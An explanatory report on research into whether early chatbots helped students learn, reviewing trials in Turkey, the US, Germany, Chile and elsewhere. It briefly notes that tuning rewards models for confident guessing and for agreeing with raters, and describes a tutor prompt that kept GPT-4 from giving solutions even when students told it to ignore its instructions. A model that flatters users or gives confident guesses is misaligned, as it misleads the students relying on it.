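# Did Early AI Chatbots Help Students Learn?

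## What does it mean to learn with a chatbot, and how is it measured?

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI system that answers almost any request in fluent text, such as a request to explain a proof or write an essay. Students began using such systems for schoolwork soon after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It drew more than a million users within days, according to Communications of the ACM. OpenAI had not designed ChatGPT for teaching, and nobody had tested whether students learned from it. Researchers have since used experiments and school records to try to find out. The evidence for schools is still thin. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800. In those studies, students generally did better work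 while they had an AI tool, but results were mixed once they worked without it.

The main difficulty in measuring learning with a chatbot is that good homework, once fair evidence that a student had learned something, is much weaker evidence when a chatbot may have written it. Researchers therefore have to decide what to count as learning and whom to compare the students with.

### The tools and their users

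A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that uses statistical patterns learned from an enormous body of text to generate a likely continuation of whatever the user types. That continuation can be false, and OpenAI (2022) warned in its launch post that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and that a slight rewording could determine whether a question got a correct answer or none.

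Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such errors to the way developers train and score the models. Some facts follow no pattern, so nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from its basic training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Developers then tune the model and judge it largely by tests that award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can only help its score. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that human raters, whose judgments guide the tuning, prefer answers that agree with them. As a result, students often get wrong answers in the same confident prose as right ones.

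The early period of student chatbot use runs from ChatGPT's release to about the end of 2024. ChatGPT was free at launch and ran on a GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. Mainland China banned OpenAI's models, and students there mostly used domestic chatbots such as Doubao, released in August 2023, and DeepSeek, whose V2.5 and R1 models came out in September 2024 and January 2025. Experiments can take a year or more to be published, so a paper's publication date doesn't reliably show whether it studied this period. Some papers from 2026 describe students working with GPT-4o.

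Students took up chatbots very quickly. The share of British undergraduates using generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% to 88% in one year (Freeman, 2025, *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*) and reached 94% by December 2025 (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*). American teenagers were slower. About a quarter had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in autumn 2024, double the share of the year before, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork*. A year later, *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found 54%, but some of the increase is because it asked about chatbots in general, not just ChatGPT. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) analysed a survey from one county in central China, where use among secondary students rose from almost nothing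 in 2022 to about 80% by June 2025.

Chatbot "use" can mean very different things. In the latest British survey, 61% of students had asked an AI assistant to explain a concept for assessed work, and 12% had put AI-generated text directly into that work.

### Assisted performance, learning gain and study efficiency

Assisted performance is how well a student does a task while the chatbot is available. An unassisted test is one that students take without AI. A learning gain is how much better students who had AI while studying do on an unassisted test than comparable students who did not, and it is negative if they do worse. Study efficiency is how much a student learns per hour of study.

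Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, measured all of them in one experiment. In spring 2025 they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Some students could use AI and had a GPT-4o account open on the screen, while the others had only ordinary sources. Graders rated essays by students allowed to use AI 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale. These ratings measure assisted performance and may partly reflect the chatbot's own writing, since a detector flagged 22 percentage points more of that group's text as machine-written.

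Both groups then took a short test without AI. The AI-allowed students scored 7.2 percentage points above the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, again without AI, the gap was 3.9 points. Both gaps are learning gains, and because both groups had studied for about 33 minutes, the AI-allowed students also learned more per hour. Many other experiments let students stop when they like, so a difference in scores reflects both how well and how long they studied.

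Rule-breaking can distort results even on a test meant to be taken without help. More students in the AI-allowed group broke the rules on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains 17 to 22% of the immediate gain. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so that result avoids this problem, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker. If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

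Learning should be measured with a test, because students can misjudge how much they have learned. The students allowed to use AI scored better than the others but rated their own knowledge no higher. Students who had worked without AI guessed that using it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the effect that Contractor and Reyes measured.

### A worked example

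Suppose two classes study the same unit, but only one uses a chatbot for homework. All the numbers are invented, and scores are out of 100.

| | Class with chatbot | Class without |
|---|---|---|
| Test before the unit | 30 | 30 |
| Average homework score | 90 | 75 |
| Hours of study | 8 | 12 |
| Exam without AI | 54 | 60 |
| Exam points gained per hour | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The chatbot class scored 15 points higher than the other class on homework but 6 points lower on the exam. It also improved more per hour of study, gaining 24 points in 8 hours while the other class gained 30 in 12. A journalist could truthfully report that the chatbot improved students' work, harmed their learning, or made their study more efficient. The efficiency claim needs particular care because students usually learn more in their first hours on a topic than in their last, so a class that stops early may look efficient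 whatever tools it used.

The exam gap can look large or small depending on the unit. As a percentage, it is 6 points out of 60, or 10%, regardless of how widely scores spread. The other common unit is the standard deviation (SD), which measures that spread. Where scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students fall within one SD of the average. If the SD on this exam is 12 points, the gap is 6/12, or 0.5 SD, and the average student in the chatbot class would rank at about the 31st percentile of the other class. If the SD is 24 points, the gap is only 0.25 SD, and that student would rank at about the 40th percentile.

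Percentages have their own weakness because they depend on where the scale starts. If the test gains 40 points' worth of questions that everybody answers correctly, the averages become 94 and 100. The gap is now 6%, but its size in SD has not changed.

Similar percentage drops in scores can be very different when measured in standard deviations (SD). *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a Turkish mathematics trial in which students with a plain chatbot scored 17% lower on the exam, which Contractor and Reyes convert to 0.19 SD. In the Chinese county, exam scores fell by 20% within six months after students started using AI, which Strömberg and colleagues give as 1.4 SD. The second SD figure is about seven times the first because the SD was almost as large as the average score in the Turkish trial, but only about a seventh of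 it in the Chinese data.

Part of the reason is that Strömberg and colleagues averaged each student's marks over seven to nine subjects. A student's good and bad results partly cancel in such an average, so students differ less than they do in any single subject. The researchers estimate that this roughly halves the SD. Measured against the spread within single subjects, the loss would be about 0.7 SD, which is still very large.

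Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 randomized trials of educational programmes, and about 0.29 SD for structured tutoring by humans. The immediate gain in their study was 7.2 points, or 0.28 SD. Scores on a five-question quiz about material that students have just read rise much more readily than scores on a broad standardized test, so the similar figures don't show that half an hour with a chatbot is worth a tutoring programme. Published effects may also be inflated by publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than others.

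### Finding out whether the chatbot caused the difference

The invented table doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the gap, because the class that had it might also have had the worse teacher. Any simple comparison of users with non-users has the same problem. *Generative AI Usage and Exam Performance* (2024) reports that students who used generative AI scored 6.71 points lower on a final exam with an average of about 45 and a pass mark of 41. The analysis adjusts for course of study and other background variables, but students who were already struggling may have been more likely to use the tool. In the Chinese county, by contrast, students in the top third on earlier exams were more likely to take up AI than those in the bottom third.

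A randomized trial assigns students by chance to either get the AI tool or go without it, so the groups differ systematically only in that. The students without it form the comparison group, and their results are used to estimate what the others would have scored without AI.

Researchers can randomly assign who may use a chatbot, but they can rarely control who actually uses it. At Middlebury, about 70% of the students who were allowed AI used it. The 7.2-point gain is the average over everyone in that group, including those who didn't use AI. Researchers call this the intention-to-treat effect. To estimate the effect of using AI, they divide this gain by the difference in use between the groups, which gives about 10.4 points, or 0.41 SD. This assumes that being allowed to use AI had no effect on students who never used it. A university deciding whether to permit AI needs the 7.2-point estimate,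 while the 10.4-point estimate is more useful to a student deciding whether to use it.

The distinction matters most when the groups being compared barely differ in how many students use the chatbot. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, built an AI assistant for an econometrics course in Chile and emailed a random third of the students to encourage them to try it. Reported use rose by 11 percentage points, and midterm scores did not measurably change. This is weak evidence against the assistant, because even if using it raised a student's score by a large 0.4 SD, an 11-point difference in use would have moved the group average by only about 0.04 SD, too little to detect among 303 students.

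Where nobody has run a trial, researchers often use difference-in-differences. They take the change in results among students who started using AI and subtract the change over the same period among students who did not. This removes fixed differences between the groups and the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a harder exam. The remainder is the effect of AI only if both groups' results would have changed by the same amount without it, an assumption known as parallel trends. Strömberg and colleagues checked part of this assumption and found that, before adoption, future users and never-users had almost identical exam scores that moved together. This check cannot rule out that some students started using AI just as they lost interest in school.

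*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) applies the method to courses instead of students, comparing those whose work AI could easily do with those whose work it could not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Grades in the more exposed courses rose by 0.039 grade points relative to the others, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The pandemic had disturbed grades shortly before ChatGPT arrived, so the comparison requires assuming either that this disturbance faded or that it lasted. Grades are also an imprecise measure of learning because they commonly combine supervised exams with coursework that students can do with AI. Better coursework done with AI could therefore hide a loss of learning.

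### Compared with what?

A learning gain also depends on what the comparison group had in place of the chatbot. If those students had no help at all, the measured gain includes the effects of everything that came with the chatbot, such as extra hours of practice or a teacher in the room. This applies to a trial in Nigeria, where teacher-guided after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot raised scores by 0.24 SD compared with students without AI.

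A textbook is a harder comparison for a chatbot, because it contains the material too. In a Berlin trial that Contractor and Reyes summarize, students who read economics excerpts with a GPT-4-based tutor scored 0.34 SD higher than students who had only the excerpts. A search engine is closest to what most students would have used before 2022. Compared with web browsing, ChatGPT made almost no difference to students learning Esperanto at the University of Nottingham (0.04 SD). But medical students in China who revised orthopaedics with it scored 0.40 SD higher than those who used ordinary internet resources.

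Matching a human teacher could count as a success for a cheap tool. In another Chinese trial, medical interns scored about the same on an exam whether they had ChatGPT-assisted instruction or standard bedside teaching (-0.07 SD), but both groups came close to full marks, so the exam had little room to show a difference. Contractor and Reyes exclude trials against human tutoring from their comparison of studies because these trials measure AI's value relative to the tutor and provide little evidence of its absolute effect on learning.

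As AI tools have spread, comparison groups without AI have become harder to find. Because 94% of British undergraduates use generative AI for assessed work, the few who don't are unlikely to be typical students. A researcher who wants an ordinary class without AI will usually have to ban it.

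## What did the first experiments find?

When researchers ran the earliest trials, many students still hardly used chatbots. *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a free online coding course Stanford University ran in spring 2023, only about 2% of students said they used ChatGPT outside the class. Comparison groups in this period therefore had fairly little chatbot use. Students nearly always did better work while they had the tool, but on later tests some did worse than the comparison group, some did about the same and some did better.

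### A loss on the exam in Turkey

The best-known early trial is the Turkish one, which Bastani and colleagues ran at a large high school in autumn 2023. They posted a first version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, in July 2024 and published the final one in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Nearly a thousand students in grades nine to eleven took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

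In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic and worked through examples on the board. Students then did a set of practice exercises, followed by an exam without books or laptops. Teachers wrote each exam problem to closely resemble a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards the course grade, so students had a reason to get the exercises right by any means they could.

Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes worked with their textbooks and notes, without laptops. A second group had laptops with a plain GPT-4 chat window, and a third had a GPT-4 version that gave hints. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, so the groups were comparable even though whole classes were assigned together. The table shows average scores out of 100, adjusted for earlier grades and for differences between teachers and graders.

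| | Practice, with any AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42 (+48%) | 27 (-17%) |
| Hint-giving GPT-4 | 65 (+127%) | 32 (no detectable change) |

The direction of the loss is better established than its size. The simple comparison of averages that Bastani and colleagues committed to before collecting the data shows a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11%. Their other variants of the adjusted analysis give losses of about 13% to 21%. For the hint-giving version, the margin of error rules out a gain or loss of more than about 3 points (roughly 0.1 SD), so the finding of no change isn't just a result of having too few students.

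Distraction from the laptops themselves is unlikely to explain the result. The comparison classes had no laptops, but the classes with the hint-giving version did, and they showed no loss. A more serious limit is that students took the exam straight after practice, with no later test to show whether the loss lasted. The trial also covered only one subject at one school. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that the harm had come as a surprise and that the team had tested only one tool with fairly simple instructions.

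### How the hint-giving version worked

Both versions used the same model and chat window but had different system prompts, the hidden instructions a developer places ahead of the user's first message. For the plain version, the researchers put the practice problem in the prompt, asked GPT-4 to tutor the student through it, and told it to follow the student's instructions carefully. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and GPT-4 typically responded with a full solution.

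The prompt for the hint-giving version was much longer. GPT-4 had to ask students to show their work before it helped them, point out any mistake, and start with as little information as possible, adding more only if they still struggled. It could confirm a correct answer but could not give the full solution, even if a student told it to ignore its instructions.

Teachers also supplied material for each problem. In one exercise, students had to find the line through (-2, 3) parallel to 2x - 3y + 5 = 0. The prompt contained the answer, 2x - 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps leading to it. If a student had not started, GPT-4 was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If a student gave the slope as 2 instead of 2/3, GPT-4 was to warn them that the slope can't be read directly from an equation in that form.

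This helps explain the large gain during practice. Students could keep trying until the chatbot, which had the right answer, confirmed theirs, so the 127% figure measures only how well they performed with its help.

The hint-giving version also differed from plain GPT-4 in two ways. It withheld answers, and it had the correct ones to work from, while plain GPT-4 solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues think withholding answers mattered more than having the correct ones. Students did worse on practice problems where plain GPT-4 tended to reason wrongly, but not detectably worse on the matching exam problems. That is reasonable evidence, though a version that withheld answers without having the solutions would have tested the point directly.

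Some press coverage did not distinguish between the versions. The Tech & Learning headline *High School Math Students Used A GPT-4 AI Tutor. They did Worse* is true only of students who used the plain version.

### Did students notice that they had learned less?

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned in the session and how well they had done. Students with plain GPT-4 scored lower than the comparison group, but their ratings were not detectably lower. Students with the hint-giving version rated their performance higher than the comparison group rated its own, although the two groups' scores were about the same.

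The survey also asked students how many minutes of exam time they would give up to have the chatbot's help. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the plain version offered over two minutes more, and those who had used the hint-giving version offered nearly four minutes more. Giving up time made sense for a student who wanted a better mark, because the chatbot did raise scores while it was available, so it doesn't mean that students thought the chatbot had taught them more. They also couldn't see how they would have done without it, so they had little way of noticing a loss of five points.

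### Large gains in practice and little change afterwards

Other early trials found no such loss. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) describes an experiment with Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code from plain-language requests. Like ChatGPT, Codex could do a beginner's exercises, though it is not a general-purpose chatbot. It solved 41 of the 45 exercises in this course when given only their text.

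The learners were 69 children aged 10 to 17 who had never programmed in a text-based language. The researchers paired children with similar scores on a preliminary test and randomly chose one from each pair to get Codex. Over seven sessions, the children worked through the exercises in Python, a common programming language. In each exercise, they wrote a short program and then modified it. The Codex group could use the tool only for the first step.

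Children with Codex scored 80% on the code-writing tasks and took 210 seconds per task, while those without it scored 44% and took 361 seconds. In about half of the tasks where children used Codex, they handed in its code unchanged. A day after the training ended, everyone wrote programs without Codex, and the two groups scored 61% and 63%. A week later, the Codex group scored 59% and the other group 50%, but with so few children, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

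The test may slightly understate how well the Codex group did. The researchers scored each child only on topics the child had got at least halfway through. In the Codex group, 23 of 33 children finished the last and hardest topic, compared with 9 of 36 in the other group, so more of the Codex children were scored on it.

In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) also taught Python to beginners, who were university students in a German laboratory. In June 2024 they ran two experiments, with 107 and 69 students. Everyone took a 20-question test, spent 45 minutes on short lessons with exercises, and then took a matching test without AI. About half could use GPT-3.5 during the exercises. Students earned a euro for each correct answer on the final test and nothing for the exercises.

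In the first experiment, the laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting, which nobody had intended. Students with the chatbot improved by 5.4 questions between the tests, and those without it improved by 4.8. Three weeks later the researchers repeated the experiment with copying enabled, and the improvements were 5.0 and 4.2. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. Copying did make a clear difference to practice, where students with the chatbot now solved 18.0 exercises against 14.3.

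It also changed what students asked for. Requests for solutions rose from 42% to 64% of messages, and requests for explanations fell from 31% to 18%. In this report, "outsourcing" means having the chatbot produce what the student was meant to produce, and "explanation use" means asking it to explain, give hints or comment on the student's own work.

Lehmann and colleagues argue that students who outsource work to a chatbot go faster but learn less deeply. Chatbot users with the ability to copy finished 1.7 more exercises than those without it, and the two groups had about the same test scores. But when the researchers compared students who had finished the same number of exercises, those who could copy solved 1.4 fewer test questions. This adjustment is hard to interpret because exercises solved by the chatbot count as finished. It may partly compare a student who did ten exercises with one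 who did six and copied four, and those two would be unlikely to learn the same amount. The corresponding finding, that students who used the chatbot for explanations scored better, has the further weakness that students chose what to ask.

As in Turkey, students misjudged the chatbot's effect. On a five-point scale, those with the chatbot rated their learning about a third of a point higher than students without it who had improved just as much.

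### Who gained?

Lehmann and colleagues also conclude that chatbots widen the gap between stronger and weaker students. Students who scored above the median on the first test gained more from having the chatbot. For those below it, the estimated effect on the final test was almost exactly zero, and the harm the researchers report for this group appears only after they adjust for the number of exercises students finished.

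The children with Codex show a similar pattern. Among those who did well on the preliminary test, the Codex group scored 86% on writing programs a week later, compared with 63% for the group without it. Among the weaker children, the scores were 34% with Codex and 36% without. Each of these groups had fewer than twenty children. In the much larger Turkish trial, earlier grades made no detectable difference to how the chatbot affected exam scores. The chatbot narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap returned on the exam.

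### The trouble with letting students choose

In May 2023, Nie and colleagues offered GPT-4 to a random 60% of the 5,831 students, from 146 countries, who were still active after the first week of the Stanford course. These students could choose whether to use it, through a chat page on the course site. The prompts discouraged GPT-4 from solving homework outright. Later that month, everyone could take an optional exam.

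Only 14.2% of the students with access to GPT-4 used it before the exam, but offering it seems to have discouraged students from participating in the course. Of the students with access, 44.1% took the exam, compared with 48.4% of the others, and homework completion was lower by a similar amount. This surprised the researchers, because earlier additions to the same course had raised participation.

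Students' use of GPT-4 can hardly explain this drop. If the offer had changed only the users' behaviour, their exam participation would have had to fall by about 30 points to lower the whole group's rate by 4.3. Since 62% of users took the exam, about 93% would have had to take it without the offer, nearly twice the rate in the course as a whole. The announcement itself is a likelier cause. Nie and colleagues suggest that some people read it as bad news about programming jobs, and the drop was largest among those aged 23 to 40 and those with moderate coding experience. In the poorest countries participation seemed to rise, from 27.5% to 42.3%, but only 180 students came from them and the result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

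Users' exam scores averaged 88.4, against 86.6 for students who were offered access but didn't use it. The users may have been keener to begin with, since they had already attended more classes before GPT-4 arrived. Any simple comparison of users with non-users has this selection problem.

To get around this, Nie and colleagues scaled up the difference between everyone who was offered the chatbot and everyone who wasn't, much as Contractor and Reyes did at Middlebury. They estimate that using it raised a student's score by 6.9 points. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 14.1, and is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

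Missing exam scores are a bigger problem. Access was offered at random, but students chose whether to take the exam. Among those who took it, the group with access averaged 87.0 and the other group 86.1. If the offer kept away about 9% of the students who would otherwise have come, and those students would have averaged about 77, that would explain the whole difference even if nobody learned more. An average of 77 is only about half an SD below the rest, which is quite plausible for students about to give up. Nie and colleagues filled in missing scores with predictions based on records such as early attendance, but this helps only if those records show who was about to leave.

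The scaling also assumes that the offer had no effect on non-users. This is hard to believe, because the email offer apparently changed whether they came to the exam. The researchers also couldn't check whether students used the public ChatGPT during the exam.

Lehmann and colleagues tried another way to avoid the selection problem in two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university, also in spring 2023. They had no record of who used ChatGPT, so they generated solutions with GPT-3.5 and measured how closely the 113 students' homework resembled them. They then used ChatGPT's outages as a natural experiment, because an outage takes the tool away from whoever happens to be working at the time. They estimated that handing in code identical to ChatGPT's lowered the grade on each later question by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that outsourcing work to ChatGPT leaves students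 less prepared for the next exercise, but it doesn't show how they would do on an unassisted test, because the later questions were also homework that students could do with ChatGPT.

### Small trials with better news

Several small trials reported clear benefits, but most of these benefits depend heavily on what the comparison group had. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 participants worked on problems from four areas of mathematics. Those who saw ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. The gains from ChatGPT's help and from help written by human tutors were statistically indistinguishable. The trial is good evidence that ChatGPT could write useful explanations, but it doesn't show what students do when they can ask for the answer.

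The two Chinese medical trials described earlier compared ChatGPT with stronger alternatives. Students who used ChatGPT did better than those who used ordinary internet resources in one trial, but only as well as those taught at the bedside in the other.

Some studies had no comparison group. Adkins, at Cornerstone University in Michigan, gave 50 students on academic probation an exam, had them study with ChatGPT, and then gave them an equivalent exam. Scores rose significantly. But by the second exam, the students had seen one version of it and had more time to study, and either could have raised their scores without ChatGPT.

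Publication bias probably also inflates the results of small trials the most. With fifty students in each group, a difference usually has to be at least about 0.4 SD to be statistically significant, so significant results tend to be overestimates.

### Why did the results differ?

The results of the larger trials and the laboratory experiments disagree less when they are put on the same scale. The table shows the differences between students with and without the tool, measured in standard deviations (SD). The ranges are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the published results.

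| Trial | Tool | Practice with the tool | Later test | Range for later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children writing code, next day | Codex | +1.67 | -0.05 | -0.52 to +0.42 |
| Turkey, plain version | GPT-4 | +0.48 | -0.19 | -0.35 to -0.04 |
| Turkey, hint-giving version | GPT-4 | +1.26 | -0.01 | -0.11 to +0.08 |
| Stanford, everyone with access | GPT-4 | not measured | +0.05 | -0.03 to +0.12 |
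| Germany, copying blocked | GPT-3.5 | +0.19 | +0.09 | -0.22 to +0.40 |
| Germany, copying enabled | GPT-3.5 | +0.53 | +0.20 | -0.17 to +0.58 |

The Codex trial found no effect, but it was so small that its results are compatible with both a loss twice as large as the Turkish one and a substantial gain. The two German experiments are more informative when combined. They suggest a gain of about 0.1 SD, with a range from -0.1 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with the Turkish loss of 0.19 SD. The difference between the German and Turkish results is therefore probably real.

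A better model does not seem to explain the different results, since the students who lost ground had GPT-4 and the German students had the weaker GPT-3.5. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, also found no significant difference between model versions.

How the chatbot responded when a student asked for the answer mattered more. The strongest evidence is the comparison between the two versions in the Turkish experiment, because the model, school and exams were the same and students got one version or the other by chance. Students with the hint-giving version scored about 5 points higher on the exam than those with the plain one, or 3 points higher in the simpler comparison.

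But outsourcing did not always lead to a measurable loss. The children with Codex often handed in its code untouched, and the German students mostly asked for solutions once they could copy them. Both groups still had reason to do some of the work themselves. The children had to modify each program by hand right after writing it, and researchers checked every submission and sent back the faulty ones with comments. The German students earned money only for what they could do at the end. In Turkey, by contrast, students earned marks for correct practice answers, and they could copy an answer and move on.

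Benefits were more common where students had to take in new information than where they had to practise a procedure. A possible explanation is that students reading about carbon capture or revising orthopaedics have plenty to ask about, while the obvious thing to ask for when solving a page of equations is the solution. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of AI users as working with the tool rather than having it write for them. This explanation fits most of the results, but the trials being compared also differed in age group, country and length. None of them kept the chatbot and exercises the same and varied only whether practice counted towards the grade.

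## How hard was it to use an early chatbot for study?

ChatGPT was very easy to operate. A student typed a sentence into a box and got a fluent answer, with nothing to install and no commands to learn. This ease didn't guarantee that students would try it, as Nie and colleagues found in the Stanford coding course. Students who used a chatbot for study also had to make several decisions that a teacher or textbook normally makes, which was much harder than operating it.

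### What the student had to supply

Textbook authors write for a certain level, put the topics in order and add exercises that readers can use to check whether they are ready to move on. A teacher knows what the class covered last week and can see a student's mistakes. An early chatbot had none of this information unless the student typed it in.

Suppose a biology student preparing for a statistics exam has lost marks for writing that p = 0.03 in a drug trial means there is a 3% chance that the drug doesn't work. It actually means that if the drug did nothing, chance would still produce a result at least this strong 3% of the time.

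A poor prompt would be "Explain p-values." The chatbot would probably reply with a reasonable definition, perhaps using terms the course hasn't introduced. The student could easily find it familiar and stop there, still misunderstanding p-values.

A better prompt would be "I'm taking first-year statistics for biologists. We've covered sampling and the normal distribution but not Bayes' theorem. I lost marks for writing that p = 0.03 means a 3% chance the drug doesn't work. Ask me one question at a time until I find my mistake, and don't explain it unless I've failed twice. Then give me new results to interpret until I get three right in a row."

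| What the student needs | Where it usually comes from | What the better prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| The right question | A teacher's comments on marked work | The sentence that lost marks |
| Course context | The syllabus and lecture notes | Topics covered and not yet covered |
| Level | A textbook chosen for the course | First-year statistics for biologists |
| Order of topics | Chapters or a lesson plan | The mistake first, then new results |
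| A point to stop | Exercises or a test | Three correct interpretations in a row |

The better prompt takes a minute or two to type, but the student can write it only because a teacher has already marked the mistake. Developers have since built some of these decisions into "study modes", settings that make a chatbot act more like a tutor.

### What novices typed

Many people treated a chatbot like a search engine. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), researchers observed 16 people, not students, using chatbots for help with software. One typed in keywords from the task and struggled through several rounds of clarification. Another couldn't tell whether a prompt was any good. Only two broke the task into steps in their prompts and got the output they wanted. Participants called the prompting guidelines "not necessary" because they found it faster to keep trying.

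Trial and error is a poor way to learn prompting. *How to Ask the AI* (2026) points out that the same prompt can produce different answers on different attempts. A student who rewords a question and gets a clearer explanation therefore can't be sure the new wording was the reason. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, found that people who lacked AI expertise or prompted opportunistically were largely inefficient at getting language models to solve their tasks, according to the summary in *An Empirical Categorization of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024).

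Students also tended to stop after one answer. *ChatGPT is useful for learning languages* (2025), a news item from Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, describes a group of Chinese students who used ChatGPT to learn Spanish. The vast majority asked no follow-up question. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review by Walker and Vorvoreanu for Microsoft, cites research in which students who re-prompted the chatbot and edited its output did better than those who copied the output or used the chatbot only as an information source. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so existing differences between them may explain the result.

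Most students know that they can ask for an explanation. In the Middlebury chat logs from spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes found that 56% of the students allowed to use AI asked it to explain concepts, while 29% asked for drafts and 16% for summaries of readings. A test in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what students leave out of such requests. The test was given to first-year programming students at the University of Toronto Mississauga. For each question, they read about a fellow student stuck on some code and had to provide a prompt that would help that person learn, not just get the answer.

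The researchers scored the prompts on six elements, and the average score was 24% of the maximum. Students often described the problem and what was going wrong, earning 54 to 61% of the available credit for those two elements. They hardly ever gave the learner's level, told the chatbot to act as a tutor or said what it should hold back. Students had not learned to include these last three through everyday use by autumn 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release. The score measures only whether a prompt contains the six elements, so a higher score doesn't show that a student learned more.

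### Easy to operate, but easy to learn with?

Students mostly rated chatbots well. *ChEDDAR* (2023) analyses logs of students using ChatGPT while learning to write in English. Students rated their satisfaction 4 or 5 out of 5 for 80% of requests for help with language and 76% of requests for revision. At Middlebury, 88% of AI users said it was helpful for the task. Students allowed to use AI enjoyed the work somewhat more than the others, but felt no more skilled or effective.

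Such ratings can be accurate without showing anything about learning. The best example is *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers taught introductory construction concepts to undergraduates at Michigan Technological University who had no background in the subject. All the students first studied the same slides. The researchers then randomly assigned them to keep reviewing the slides, question a chatbot however they liked, or question the same chatbot with a fixed set of prompts. The analysis includes 95 students. The chatbot drew on the course material, so neither AI group had to supply that context.

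Students who questioned the chatbot freely rated its clarity at 1.46 on a scale from -3 to +3, while those who used slides rated the slides at 0.77. But there is no good evidence that the chatbot group learned more. On a test immediately afterwards, without the chatbot, they scored 15.7 out of 27 and the slides group scored 15.4, a difference of 0.09 SD with an approximate 95% range from -0.4 to +0.6.

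### Giving students the questions

Students with the fixed prompts did much better. For each topic, they asked the chatbot for a two- or three-sentence explanation, the most important points in order, and a real-world example showing the concept's key features. They then asked which other concept students often confuse with it and what the most important misconception about it is. They had to finish all five prompts before moving to another topic.

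These students scored 18.9 out of 27, which was 0.86 SD above the slides group (range roughly 0.3 to 1.4) and 0.78 SD above the students who used the same chatbot freely. Their clear advantage was on questions that required explanations, where they scored 12.4 out of 18 and the slides group scored 9.7. On multiple-choice questions, the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

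Hou and colleagues base the prompts on generative learning theory, which holds that students learn by selecting information, organizing it and connecting it to what they already know. But here the chatbot does much of this for them, since it picks the key points and finds the example. A simpler explanation is that the prompts ensured good coverage. The researchers had in effect chosen the questions, their order and when to stop, so every student who followed the prompts got a definition, an example and a warning about a common error for each topic. That kind of material helps with explanation questions.

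The size of the gain is uncertain, and not only because the groups were small. The researchers excluded 24 of the 119 students they recruited because their responses were incomplete, ranging from 11% of the free chatbot group to 27% of the slides group. They say that everyone had the same review time but also that time spent varied, so the students with prompts may have studied for longer. They also gave no later test to check whether the gain lasted.

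### Giving students advice

Most universities are more likely to send students advice than to make them follow a script. Gallegos tested such advice in the Chilean econometrics course at the end of 2025. The first emails, which only encouraged students to try the course assistant, had not measurably changed midterm scores. Before the final exam, a random half of the students got three new emails with advice to use the assistant as a step-by-step tutor and to check the answers, along with prompts for generating practice questions and feedback.

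Students who were sent the advice scored 3.5 points higher on the final exam than the others, who averaged 54 out of 100, a gain of 0.22 SD (range 0.02 to 0.41). The advice raised the share who passed the exam from about 65% to 77%. For business students, whose exam had two kinds of question, almost all of the gain was on open questions, as in Michigan. The estimate may be somewhat low, because about a third of the comparison group said they had also seen the advice, often through friends.

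The advice also raised students' rating of the assistant's helpfulness from 2.6 out of 5 to about 3.2. The lower rating, which covered the semester, was well below those for problem sets (4.4) and sessions with teaching assistants (3.7).

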